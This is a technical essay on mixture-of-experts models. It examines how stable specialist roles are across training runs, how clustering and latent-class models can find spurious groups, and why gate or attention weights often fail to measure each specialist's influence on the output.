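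Similar specialists are also hard to tell apart. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study mixtures fitted to the full distribution of outcomes. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two of k specialists. Their upper bound on the error in recovering individual specialists is proportional to

Δ^−(2k−2) × √(log n / n).

Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 4 when there are two specialists and by 256 when there are five, but does not change the bound for the system's overall prediction. If the gate uses just one specialist per input (hard gating), the penalty for similarity disappears, and the function used on each input can be recovered even when two specialists are identical. This favours hard gating when the goal is to interpret the specialists. The bounds may not be as tight as possible, and the analysis assumes that the number of specialists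 is correct and that training finds the best possible fit. Experiments by Mittal and colleagues give good reason to doubt that training does so.

### How much changes between runs

Two training runs can produce the same roles with different numbering, for example when the first specialist handles day images in one run and the second specialist handles them in the other. The roles themselves change if a third run separates highways from city streets instead. Nowlan and Hinton found both stable and changing roles in their vowel experiments. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, one specialist handled all four front vowels, such as those in "heed" and "head", in every simulation. Different runs divided the back vowels among several specialists in different ways.

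The division also depended on the gate's input. When the input included the speaker's identity, the gate tended to group speakers roughly into men, women and children, although nobody had given it those categories. In a typical run, one specialist handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children. No specialist handled most of the women; 43 per cent went to a third specialist and 29 per cent to the one that handled most of the children.

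More recent work on images also finds that broad divisions recur. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained networks whose early layers are common to all images and whose later layers split into 4, 8 or 16 branches, with a gate choosing two branches per image. They trained ten networks of each size from different random starting points and compared how the branches represented 1,854 kinds of object. The 40 branches from the four-branch networks fell into two groups, one responding mainly to living and organic things and the other to artificial ones. The same split predominated with 8 and 16 branches, so there are far fewer recurring roles than branches. More specific labels were less reliable, and one branch that seemed to specialise in deer turned out, on a wider set of images, to respond to grainy textures.

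*PRISM* (2026), which trains one network to combine several existing vision models, also reports a stable pattern. After the researchers matched experts between runs, the same source models tended to go with the same groups of experts, though less distinctly in the deepest layer. The experts in both studies share other layers, which may make their roles more stable than those of complete, separately initialised specialists.

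Another test is to vary the number of specialists. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) recorded which specialist had the lowest error on each training image, which measures competence directly. Most patterns were consistent whether there were 5 specialists or 20, and no specialist was ever completely inactive. The researchers had started the gate from clusters of similar images, which may have helped. Even so, specialists shared many of the 200 classes, so a class name often did not identify a single best specialist.

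A role found in one training run is weak evidence about the design when performance varies between runs. In the emotion-recognition study, accuracy ranged from 58.2 to 71.6 per cent over six runs that differed only in their random starting points.

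## Groups found by clustering or latent-class models

Engineers can also fix the groups before they train any specialist, even when the data have no labels. A clustering algorithm or a statistical model infers the groups from the inputs, and each specialist then trains on one group. A specialist that does better early in training can no longer change how the data are divided. But the membership score refers to a group that an algorithm proposed and nobody has observed independently.

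### From fitted groups to mixing weights

A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a blend of several bell curves, one per group. The usual fitting procedure starts from rough guesses. It computes the probability that each data point belongs to each group, then re-estimates every group's centre, width and share of the data, counting each point in proportion to those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. For a new input x, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of group k:

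P(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, σⱼ²),

where πₖ is the group's share and N(x; μₖ, σₖ²) is the height at x of a bell curve with centre μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. The engineer uses this posterior probability as the mixing weight of specialist k. Unlike a responsibility, it needs only the input.

Take two groups with centres at 0 and 4, standard deviations of 1 and equal shares. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the second group is

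x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8,

and the group's score is 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 4x)). The last column of the table gives the height of the whole mixture at x, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule and shows how typical the input is.

| Input x | Log odds, 4x − 8 | Score of second group | Height of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.199 |
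| 20 | 72 | practically 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |

An input of 20 resembles neither group. It lies 16 standard deviations from the second centre and 20 from the first, so the second group gets practically all the weight. If the engineer adds a third group centred at 20, the second group's score there falls to practically zero, although neither the input nor the second group has changed. A membership score therefore depends on which groups the model includes and does not measure how well an input fits any of them. An engineer who wants a warning about strange inputs has to check the height as well.

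The score also depends on the groups' shares and widths. If the second group makes up only a tenth of the data, its score at 2.5 falls from 0.88 to 0.45. If the shares stay equal but the second group has a standard deviation of 2, it gets practically all the weight at x = −10, on the far side of the first group. This happens because the tail of a wide curve eventually rises above the tail of a narrow one. Naming the second group "high values" would then be misleading, because it also includes very low values.

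### One population, several classes

Social scientists use the same calculation to look for kinds of people. *Finding Latent Groups in Observed Data* (Ferguson, Moore and Hull, 2020) distinguishes latent class analysis, which uses categorical answers, from latent profile analysis, which uses continuous scores. Growth mixture models look for groups in scores that change over time, such as a child's reading ability. Researchers in these fields have long argued about when an inferred group is real.

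Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that growth mixture models can find several classes in data from a single population if the data are skewed. A bell curve is symmetrical, so one curve fits a long tail badly, and a second curve placed over the tail improves the fit. For example, a model might split household incomes into "ordinary" and "rich" classes even if incomes thin out smoothly.

Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, used Bauer and Curran's model to simulate one population measured on five occasions. They drew 500 samples for each condition and fitted models with one class and with two. To choose between them they used several criteria, including the Bayesian information criterion,

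BIC = −2L + v ln n,

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, v is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. The model with the lower BIC wins. The table shows how often BIC wrongly favoured two classes when the model assumed bell curves.

| People per sample | Bell-shaped data | Slightly skewed data | More skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
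| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

Larger samples solved the problem when the data were bell-shaped. When the data were skewed, going from 200 people to 3,200 made it much worse, because a large sample makes it clear that one bell curve doesn't fit. The two-curve model that BIC selected does describe the skewed shape better, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that there are two kinds of people.

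When the researchers fitted curves that can be skewed and heavy-tailed, BIC almost never chose two classes. They recommend these curves for real data, but every simulated population had only one group, so the experiment could not show whether BIC would also miss real groups when these curves are used. On the reading scores of 3,856 American schoolchildren, BIC chose four, five or six classes depending on the assumed curve.

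In a gated mixture, a spurious class may not reduce accuracy, because a specialist for the tail could still predict well there. The explanation would still be wrong, since an engineer would describe the far end of a single range as a separate kind of case.

### The number of groups and their names

Another common criterion, AIC, replaces the penalty v ln n with 2v. With 3,200 people, each extra parameter adds about 8 points to the penalty under BIC and 2 under AIC, so AIC tends to favour more classes. Other criteria take into account how clearly the classes are separated. In *Uncovering Heterogeneity in the Measurement of Psychological Well‐Being in Non‐Western Culture*, a study of Ghanaian undergraduates, AIC and BIC were both best with five classes, while two measures of separation were best with three. The researchers kept four. They rejected five partly because four classes were more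 clearly separated, although three classes scored better still on separation.

Sometimes a criterion barely distinguishes between different numbers of classes. *Self-Efficacy as a Common Pathway*, a study of procrastination, reports BIC values for two and three classes that differ by only 1.5 points. By a standard approximation, that is evidence of about 2 to 1 in favour of three classes. AIC and a significance test favoured more classes at every step. A gated mixture built on these data would have two or three specialists depending on a difference that a new sample could easily reverse.

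After choosing the number of classes, the analyst names them, and a name can imply more than the class supports. Latent profile researchers call this the naming fallacy. For example, an algorithm might separate driving photographs into dark and bright ones, and an engineer might call the dark group "night", even though it would also contain tunnels and underground car parks and might exclude a floodlit road at midnight. A model trained on this group would specialize in dark photographs, which matters to anyone who relies on it at night. tidySEM's *SMART-LCA Checklist*, a set of reporting standards, advises researchers to choose informative names but to make clear that they are "just shorthand".

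### What validation, replication and reported uncertainty can settle

Defenders of these models reply that nobody should accept a class based on a fit criterion alone. In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén answered Bauer and Curran with new statistical tests and with principles for checking classes against outside evidence. In Muthén's example, poor development in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school.

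A link to an outside outcome makes a class useful, but it is weaker evidence that the class is a separate kind. If achievement varied smoothly and the weakest pupils dropped out most often, a class made from the lower tail would also predict dropping out. A stricter test is whether adding class membership to the mathematics scores improves the prediction.

Replication is another safeguard. *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence* recommends validating classes on independent data before using them to guide medical care, and treating them as summaries of how patients differ instead of fixed labels. Replication guards well against chance patterns in one sample, but not against a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution, because new samples will be skewed too. In the simulations with 3,200 people and the more skewed data, all 500 samples led to the same false conclusion.

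Researchers can also report how uncertain the classification is. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example had centres at 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 4. Assigning every input to its more probable group would then misclassify 16 per cent of them, even though the model is exactly right. Cintron, Loken and McCoach (2022), in *A Cautionary Note about Having the Right Mixture Model*, examine this problem with three known classes and no sampling error, and warn that the right model can still misclassify people. Reporting the average of each input's higher group probability, which is 0.84 in the two-group case, would let readers know how many errors to expect. Hard gating discards this information, which soft gating keeps.

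But the scores are only as reliable as the model behind them, and an input of 20 gets a score of almost 1. Ferguson and colleagues suggest treating any class with less than 5 per cent of the sample as possibly spurious. Even with these checks, experts can disagree. Eger and Hjerm argued that the latent classes in a 2016 study of American nationalism did not fit the data, and the original researchers replied in *Mapping culture with latent class analysis* that the critics had made false assumptions about the models.

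### Similar inputs and shared rules

Even a real group may be wrong for a specialist if, as Hinton warned, its inputs are similar but do not share a prediction rule. For example, a system might predict a car's braking distance from its speed and the temperature of a wet road. The distance in metres is 0.006 times the square of the speed in km/h when the temperature is above freezing, and 0.04 times the square when the road is icy.

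| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Above freezing | 15 m | 60 m |
| Below freezing | 100 m | 400 m |

If most recorded speeds are close to 50 or 100 while temperatures spread evenly around zero, a clustering algorithm will group the data by speed. The resulting "town" and "motorway" specialists would each have to learn both braking rules, one for above freezing and one for below. Grouping by temperature would give each specialist a single rule, but the boundary at freezing point is visible only in the braking distances, not in the distribution of the inputs. The division by speed would therefore be useless for prediction, even though "town" and "motorway" accurately name real groups.

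*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar gradients in language models. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, so two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways. Across 500 pairs of sentences, the paper found little relation between similarity in meaning and similarity in gradient.

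They then mixed 12,000 examples from finance, story writing, programming and mathematics, grouped them in several ways, and trained one small add-on to the language model per group. A router chose one add-on for each question. With Llama 2, accuracy was 38.3 per cent for random groups, 53.3 for groups with similar text and 59.1 for groups with similar gradients. A single add-on trained on all the examples scored 48.1. The comparison is imperfect because the text method used five groups and the gradient method found seven.

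The gradient groups cut across the four subjects. One group's typical words were "function", "return", "price" and "calculate", which mix programming with finance. Another group combined mathematics with programming. So groups that help prediction can be harder to name, though some were still obvious, such as the one with "happy", "girl" and "once".

Computing a gradient requires the correct answer, which is not available when the system must choose a group, so its router predicts the group from the text. The router was correct 99.4 per cent of the time, and a simpler method that picked the group with the most similar average text was correct 95.1 per cent of the time. The gradient groups therefore differ recognisably in their text, despite the finding about pairs of sentences.

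### Language models trained on clusters of text

Gururangan and colleagues' method, c-BTM, weights each cluster's language model in proportion to exp(−d²/T), where d is the text's distance from the cluster's centre. These weights are the clusters' posterior probabilities under a Gaussian mixture with equal shares and a variance of T/2 in every direction. The two-group example corresponds to T = 2. Fitting a Gaussian mixture estimates the variance from the data, whereas Gururangan and colleagues chose T by testing which value predicted text best.

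The weights have the same weakness as the score at x = 20. A document unlike anything in either cluster can get the same confident weights as a typical one. For example, at T = 0.1, squared distances of 10.1 and 10.3 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, just as distances of 0.1 and 0.3 did in the earlier example.

There is good evidence that the models specialise. With 32 clusters of web pages, each model was the best of the 32 on new documents from its own cluster. Random clusters did worse than a single model trained on everything, as random groups had in the earlier work with labelled domains. Using only the model for the nearest cluster gave a perplexity of 13.55, compared with 13.82 for the single model. Blending all 32 lowered it to 13.01 at T = 0.1 but raised it to 15.04 at T = 1, where distant models get more weight. At T = 0.1, the system therefore mainly uses models trained on similar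 text, and its performance depends on doing so.

The number of clusters is harder to interpret. The best number grew with the amount of training data and was 16 at the largest computing budget for both web pages and academic papers, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of text exist. The fitting procedure also forces clusters to be equal in size. This improved predictions with 32 clusters, but it means that cluster size doesn't reflect how common each subject is.

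Only some of the clusters are easy to name. The most characteristic words of one are "music, album, band, song, songs", which need no explanation. Those of another are "app, phone, video, mobile, casino", and naming that cluster "mobile technology" would leave out the gambling sites its model also handles. Most academic papers in environmental science and political science fell into clusters of their own, while those in computer science and physics were spread over several. On a collection with eight known sources, perplexity was 8.3 for models trained on clusters, 8.4 for models trained on the sources and 8.5 for a single model. The labelled sources are easier to explain, and using them instead of clusters raised perplexity by only 0.1 on that collection.

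A further experiment compared weighting models by similarity of text with weighting them by competence. It used six classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Weighting four models by distance gave an average accuracy of 68.8 per cent. Weighting them by how well they handled the solved examples gave 69.6 per cent, and using eight more labelled examples to measure this gave 71.9 per cent. The model most specialised in films is not always the best at judging film reviews, and topic clusters cannot show which model is.

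### Newer systems

Researchers have since applied the approach to images and video. *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models* (Villagra, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of eight complete image generators, each trained on one cluster of pictures. The generators turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, and at each step a router estimates which cluster the unfinished picture belongs to. The researchers measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Blending all eight generators, weighted by the router's probabilities, gave an FID of 47.9, while using only the two most probable gave 22.6. When all eight were blended, most were working on pictures unlike their training data, and their errors affected the result even at reduced weight.

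The role by assignment is well supported in this system. When the router picked one generator, that generator's cluster ranked 1.54 on average out of eight in closeness to the unfinished picture, where a random choice would average 4.5. The evidence for competence is weaker. Villagra and colleagues report that the chosen generators' predictions were 3.6 degrees from the blended prediction, compared with 5.1 degrees for the others. But the blend is made from the chosen generators' predictions, so those predictions would tend to be closer to it even if they were no better.

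Other systems train the router directly on the cluster labels. *Paris 2.0* (2026) does this for three video generators with 11 billion parameters each, and *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the cluster assignments as "ground-truth" labels for its router. A router that predicted every label correctly would reproduce the clustering algorithm's decisions, but its accuracy would be no evidence that those decisions were good.

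Maschan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Decentralized Autoregressive Generation*, train models that answer questions about pictures on separate clusters and report results about as good as those of ordinary training. They also prove that separate models can in principle reproduce a model trained on everything. The underlying idea is the law of total probability,

p(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) p(y | x, k),

which holds for any division of the data, including a random one. The theorem therefore explains why dividing the data need not lose anything, but it gives no reason to think that the clusters mean something. Random clusters fail in practice because each model sees fewer examples and gains no simpler task in return.

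The router in *Federate the Router* (2026) groups users' questions by similarity, records each available language model's measured accuracy and cost on each group, and chooses a model from those figures. It does not assume that the clusters determine what each model is good at. An engineer can add a new model by testing it on the existing questions. The claim "this model is best on cluster 12" is therefore based on test results instead of the model's training data, but it describes only average performance. If cluster 12 mixed questions that need different rules, as the "town" group mixes icy roads with clear ones, the model with the best average could still be the wrong choice for many of them.

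## What the mixing weights leave out

A specialist's weight may be a poor measure of how much it influenced the answer, even when the system has chosen the right specialist. People who build gated mixtures often assume that the weight does measure this influence. *Multi-Modal Tumor Survival Prediction via Graph-Guided Mixture of Experts* (2026), for instance, describes weights that "indicate the significance associated with each expert's output". We can test this assumption by comparing a specialist's weight with its effect on the answer.

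### The effect of removing a model

Suppose an engineer removes model i and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. The other models contributed F − wᵢfᵢ to the original output and had a total weight of 1 − wᵢ, so the new output is

F₋ᵢ = (F − wᵢfᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ).

Subtracting this from F gives the effect of model i:

F − F₋ᵢ = wᵢ(fᵢ − F) / (1 − wᵢ).

The effect depends on the weight and on how far the model's prediction is from the blend. The table shows two cases in which the first model has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1.

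| First model's prediction | Second model's prediction | Output | Effect of second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 100.2 | 0.1 × 1.8 / 0.9 = 0.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 110 | 0.1 × 90 / 0.9 = 10 |

The second model's weight is the same in both rows, but its effect is fifty times as large in the second.

With three models, the one with the largest weight can have no effect on the output. If the predictions are 25, 20 and 30 and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the output is 25. Without the first model, the other two would also average 25.

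The weight does have an exact meaning, which is easier to see if we rewrite the effect as

F − F₋ᵢ = wᵢ(fᵢ − F₋ᵢ).

Adding model i moves the output a fraction wᵢ of the way towards the model's own prediction. In the second row of the table, the second model moves the output a tenth of the way from 100 to 200. Statisticians make a similar distinction between a data point's leverage, which corresponds to the mixing weight, and its influence, which corresponds to the model's effect on the output. A point has high leverage if a fitted line would follow it closely when its outcome changed, but removing a point that already lies near the line may barely move the line.

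The removal formula assumes that the remaining weights keep their proportions. That is doubtful for the tumour system, because its gate takes the specialists' predictions as input. Removing one specialist could change how the gate weights the others, so an engineer would have to rerun the gate to find the effect.

### Reasons, accuracy, scale and later steps

A weight doesn't explain the gate calculation that produced it. *CoCoAFusE* (2025) describes the mixture design as a way to shift complexity from the specialists onto the gate, and trivial experts are the extreme case. In *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Mixture of Experts for High-Dimensional Spatio-Temporal Data* (2026), the gate receives only the average of the input over time. A series that rises from 1 to 3 and one that falls from 3 to 1 have the same average, so they get the same weights, apart from random noise in the gate.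 Someone who saw a specialist get a high weight for the rising series might wrongly conclude that the rise caused it.

A gate with a stated rule avoids this problem, but the rule can be bad. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) tests a gate that favours specialists with large feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each input feature changed a prediction. The paper concludes that attributions are not automatically reliable for choosing specialists. The resulting weights also depended strongly on how the researchers reduced the attributions to one number per specialist.

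A high weight isn't evidence that the model is right, either. A group-membership score can approach 1 even for an input far from every group. *Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks* (2025) treats an expert's gate probability as its contribution, and finds that these probabilities were close to uniform among the eight active experts although the experts' measured accuracies differed. Those accuracies also need careful interpretation, because an expert inside a layer produces no answers of its own. Its "accuracy" can only be that of the whole model on questions that activated it, so an expert that the router used mainly on easy questions would look accurate.

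A model's influence also depends on the scale of its outputs. Suppose a system blends the raw scores of two classifiers with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first scores "pedestrian" at 1 and "cyclist" at 0, and the second scores them at 0 and 8. The blended scores are 0.8 and 1.6, so the system outputs "cyclist", the class scored higher by the classifier with the smaller weight. If the system instead converted each classifier's scores to probabilities with the softmax function before blending them with the same weights, "pedestrian" would win by 0.58 to 0.42.

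Processing after the blend can enlarge or erase a model's effect. In the noon photograph example, the night model raises the estimated distance from 20 metres to 21. If the car brakes whenever the estimate is below 20.5 metres, the night model prevents it from braking, despite having a weight of only 0.1. If the threshold is 25 metres, the car brakes with or without the night model.

The quantum mixture has a step of this kind. It blends the specialists' internal representations, and a classifier head then turns the blend into a prediction. The paper describes its attributions as "confound-free" because each specialist receives only its own subset of the features. This restriction establishes which features each specialist could have used. But the weights do not measure the specialists' effects on the final class, because the head may respond strongly to a small part of the blend and weakly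 to a large part.

### Local models that mislead

Control engineers studied a related problem in the 1990s. They often describe a complicated machine with several simple local models, each of which gives the rate at which the machine's state changes in one range of conditions. The combined model blends these rates using weights that depend on the state. Engineers use this approach partly because they can analyse each local model with standard methods and hope to learn how the combined model behaves.

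Shorten, Murray-Smith and colleagues (1998), in *On the interpretation of local models in blended multiple model structures*, warn that this hope is often mistaken. They consider first local models built around an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain at rest. An engineer can interpret such a model on its own only where its weight is close to 1. If the blend is meant as a full description of the system, the weight must also be nearly constant there. The second condition follows from the product rule for derivatives. For a single input x, the slope of the blend is

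F′(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)fᵢ′(x) + Σ wᵢ′(x)fᵢ(x).

The first sum is the weighted average of the specialists' slopes. The second comes entirely from changes in the weights.

The second sum can reverse the direction in which the output moves. Let x measure darkness, from 0 at noon to 1 at midnight. Suppose that for a particular scene the day model's estimate is 20 − x metres, the night model's is 30 − x, and the night model's weight is x. As darkness falls, both estimates decrease by 1 metre. The blend is

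(1 − x)(20 − x) + x(30 − x) = 20 + 9x,

so the system's estimate increases by 9 metres. An engineer who knew both specialists perfectly, and knew the weights at one moment, would still be wrong about how the system responds to darkness.

Shorten and colleagues used linear approximations of a mathematical helicopter model at every knot of airspeed from hover to 10 knots. Interpolating between the coefficients of these approximations gave sensible results. When they instead treated the blend as a full description and included the changes in the weights, its behaviour did not match the local models even at the speeds for which those models had been built. Adding more local models would not have helped. The weights were the same under both readings, so the correct one cannot be identified from them. It depends on how the engineers obtained the local models.

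Very different local models can also fit the same data. Suppose a system's state x increases at a rate of 6 when x = 2. The formulas 3x and 12 − 3x both give this rate, and their values are still close at x = 2.1, where they give 6.3 and 5.7. But from x = 2, the state grows without limit under the first formula and settles at 4 under the second. If the blend uses the local model only near x = 2, the data may not be enough to tell which formula is right.

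Experimenters stimulated a rabbit muscle's nerves with randomly spaced impulses and recorded the force the muscle produced at constant length. A blend of six local models fitted the recordings very well. All but the fourth were stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. The fourth was unstable, with a growth rate of 7.14. Shorten and colleagues replaced that rate with −1, which makes disturbances die away slowly, and re-estimated the model's constant terms. The altered blend fitted the original kind of data almost as well.

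The two versions diverged when the researchers simulated a steady burst of 37 impulses per second. Under random stimulation, the fourth model had been active only briefly at a time. If 7.14 is a rate per second, the model on its own would enlarge a disturbance by only 15 per cent in 20 milliseconds, but about 36-fold in half a second. The steady burst kept it active, so the original version's output drifted away while the altered version's stayed bounded. A muscle's force can't grow without limit, but the researchers plot only the two simulations for this test, without a recording from the muscle, so the comparison doesn't establish that the altered version is accurate.

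An engineer who inspected the fourth model and its weights might have concluded that the muscle becomes unstable in certain conditions. The weights would have correctly shown when the blend used that model, but the engineer would have mistaken the model's own behaviour for the muscle's.

Murray-Smith and Shorten later gave the name "Paradox of Locality" to this and similar findings that a local model can reveal very little about a system, even locally. In *On Transient Dynamics, Off-Equilibrium Behaviour and Identification in Blended Multiple Model Structures*, Murray-Smith, Johansen and Shorten discuss fitting each local model separately to nearby data as a partial remedy. This usually makes the local models easier to interpret, but it can make the blend less accurate. In their simulations of a vehicle's speed, fitting all the local models together gave better predictions.

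Only some of this applies to the mixtures in earlier sections. A detector that processes separate photographs does not feed its output into the next calculation, so errors cannot build up as they did in the muscle model. The ambiguity does apply when engineers train the specialists and gate together. If the night model's weight is zero by day, training does not correct its daytime predictions, which may be nonsense without affecting the system's accuracy. The darkness example applies to any soft gate.

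### A blend that reflects its parts

Leith and Leithead (1999), in *Analytic Framework for Blended Multiple Model Systems Using Linear Local Models*, agree that an ordinary blend may be only weakly related to its local models. They consider this a serious defect because, in the systems that interest them, several models contribute over most of the operating range, so interpreting each local model only where its weight is near 1 would leave most of that range unexplained.

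Their reply is to change the blend. Instead of blending the local models' outputs, their design blends how those outputs change and then adds up the changes. With a single input, this means choosing F so that

F′(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)fᵢ′(x).

The second sum is gone, so the new blend's slope is always the weighted average of the specialists' slopes. In the darkness example, both specialists' slopes are −1, so the new blend also falls by 1 metre, from 20 to 19.

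The example also shows a drawback of the new blend, which preserves the specialists' slopes but discards their levels. At midnight, the night model has all the weight and estimates 29 metres, but the blend gives 19. The design therefore suits local models that approximate a single smooth system, as Leith and Leithead assume, because adding up the right slopes then leads to the right levels. It would not suit two specialists that give different distances to the same car.

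For systems that change over time, Leith and Leithead prove that the new blend behaves, near any given state, like the weighted combination of its local models. Combining the local models' separate responses only approximates the response of the whole, but the error shrinks as the local models move closer together, provided that only neighbouring ones overlap. Leith and Leithead tested the design on a simulated system with three local models, using an input that kept it about midway between two of them. An ordinary blend's output clearly differed from the weighted sum of the local outputs. The new blend stayed very close to the corresponding weighted sum and was more accurate than the ordinary blend.

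Shorten and colleagues were right about ordinary blends, but their conclusion doesn't hold for every blend. Engineers can design a blend whose behaviour reflects its parts, if the parts are smooth and describe the same system.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in language processing have had a similar argument about attention. An attention layer gives each word in a text a weight, multiplies the word's internal representation by that weight, and adds the results. As in a gated mixture, the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, but they apply to words instead of models. Many papers have presented the highest-weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

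Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on trained models. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

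They then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but very different weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, a score of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so displaying the original weights is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the replacement weights did not come from any model. A trained component computes attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and searched for new weights separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also find it unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, since the average film review in the data has 179 words and the model reduces their weights to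 a single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a stricter test. They trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. They found such models, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table gives the simple model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on two tasks.

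| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversary's weights helped much less, except on a task about anaemia, where they helped as much as the originals. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that because such adversaries exist, researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

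A third study, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), applied the same operation as the removal formula. Serrano and Smith set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the rest of the model again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that weighted the sentences of a document, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted category in only about 9 to 14 per cent of cases. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same category. Similarly, if specialists agree with one another, removing the one with the highest weight would often leave the prediction unchanged.

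### Which arguments apply to gates

The argument that different weights can give the same output is weaker for a gate with few specialists. If two specialists predict 20 and 30 and the output is 21, the weights must be 0.9 and 0.1. If three specialists predict 20, 25 and 30, an output of 25 could come from the middle specialist alone or from an even blend of the other two. Three specialists still allow far fewer alternative weightings than a review of 179 words, especially if each specialist outputs probabilities for many classes.

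Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies fully to gates, which also compute their weights from the input, so weights that no trained gate would produce are not a serious rival explanation. An engineer could adapt their adversary test by training a second gate to preserve the system's outputs while changing the weights as much as possible. If the second gate succeeded, the engineer would know that other ways of dividing the work can produce the same outputs, and would have less reason to call any one specialist responsible.

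Their simplest check, which is also worth copying, was to replace the learned attention weights with equal ones. Performance barely dropped on two news-classification tasks, and on one of them F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that those tasks could not be used to test whether attention explains anything, since the models didn't need it. For a gated mixture, an ordinary ensemble may be a fairer comparison than equal weights, as it probably was for Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors.

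Jain and Wallace's main suspicion about attention was that, in the models they studied, the representation of each word can contain information about all the others, so a high weight at the position of "waste" may not reflect that word. When they used a simpler model that represents each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith also found attention more informative in models that don't mix information between words. The suspicion does not apply to separately trained specialists, because a complete specialist's prediction doesn't contain the others' predictions. Gates over complete models therefore resemble the more favourable case.

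The problem of scale carries over in part. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an item's contribution to the sum depends on both its weight and the length of the vector it multiplies. In the language model BERT, the marker that separates two passages gets very large attention weights, but its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation was −0.69), so it contributes little. An expert inside a language model can likewise have a high weight and a tiny output. The problem is less serious for specialists that all predict distances in metres, because their outputs are already on a common scale.

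*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) separates plausibility, which is whether an explanation matches people's intuitions, from faithfulness, which is whether it describes how the model actually reached its decision. Plausibility is harder to judge for gate weights than for attention weights. If attention highlights the word "waste" in a review, a reader can judge at once whether that is a plausible reason to call the review negative, but no one can judge the plausibility of "Specialist 3 had a weight of 0.9" until someone has found out what specialist 3 does.

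### When a weight is enough

A weight is a sound explanation of where an output came from if the system uses hard gating and doesn't change the result afterwards. For example, if the system used only the night model, that model produced the answer. Jain and Wallace make a similar exception for attention that selects a small part of the text, since the selected part is responsible for the output by construction.

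Even with hard gating, the answer may not depend on which model the gate chose. The removal formula is undefined when a model's weight is 1, because the other weights are all 0 and cannot be rescaled to sum to 1. The engineer must instead choose a replacement model and measure the effect as the difference between the two models' predictions. If the day model would also have estimated 30 metres, the night model produced the answer, but choosing it over the day model made no difference.

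For a soft gate, a weight close to 1 is almost as good if the predictions have limits. The distance between the output and specialist i's prediction is

|F − fᵢ| = (1 − wᵢ) |F₋ᵢ − fᵢ|.

Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with a weight of 0.95 on the specialist, the system's probability is within 0.05 of the specialist's. For predictions without such a limit, the same weight doesn't cap how far the output can be from the specialist's prediction. If the other models' combined prediction is 1,000 metres away from the specialist's, the output is 50 metres away.

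A claim about how the output responds to the input also requires the weight to be nearly constant. Under hard gating, the weight is constant except where the gate switches models. With a softmax gate over two models and a single input, the slope of a weight w is proportional to w(1 − w), so it shrinks as w approaches 1, but it can still be steep at w = 0.95 if the gate is very abrupt.

| Claim | When the weight is enough | What else an engineer needs otherwise |
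|---|---|---|
| The output is this model's prediction | The weight is 1 and no later step changes the result | The model's prediction and the final output |
| The output is close to this model's prediction | The weight is near 1 and the predictions have limits | All the predictions |
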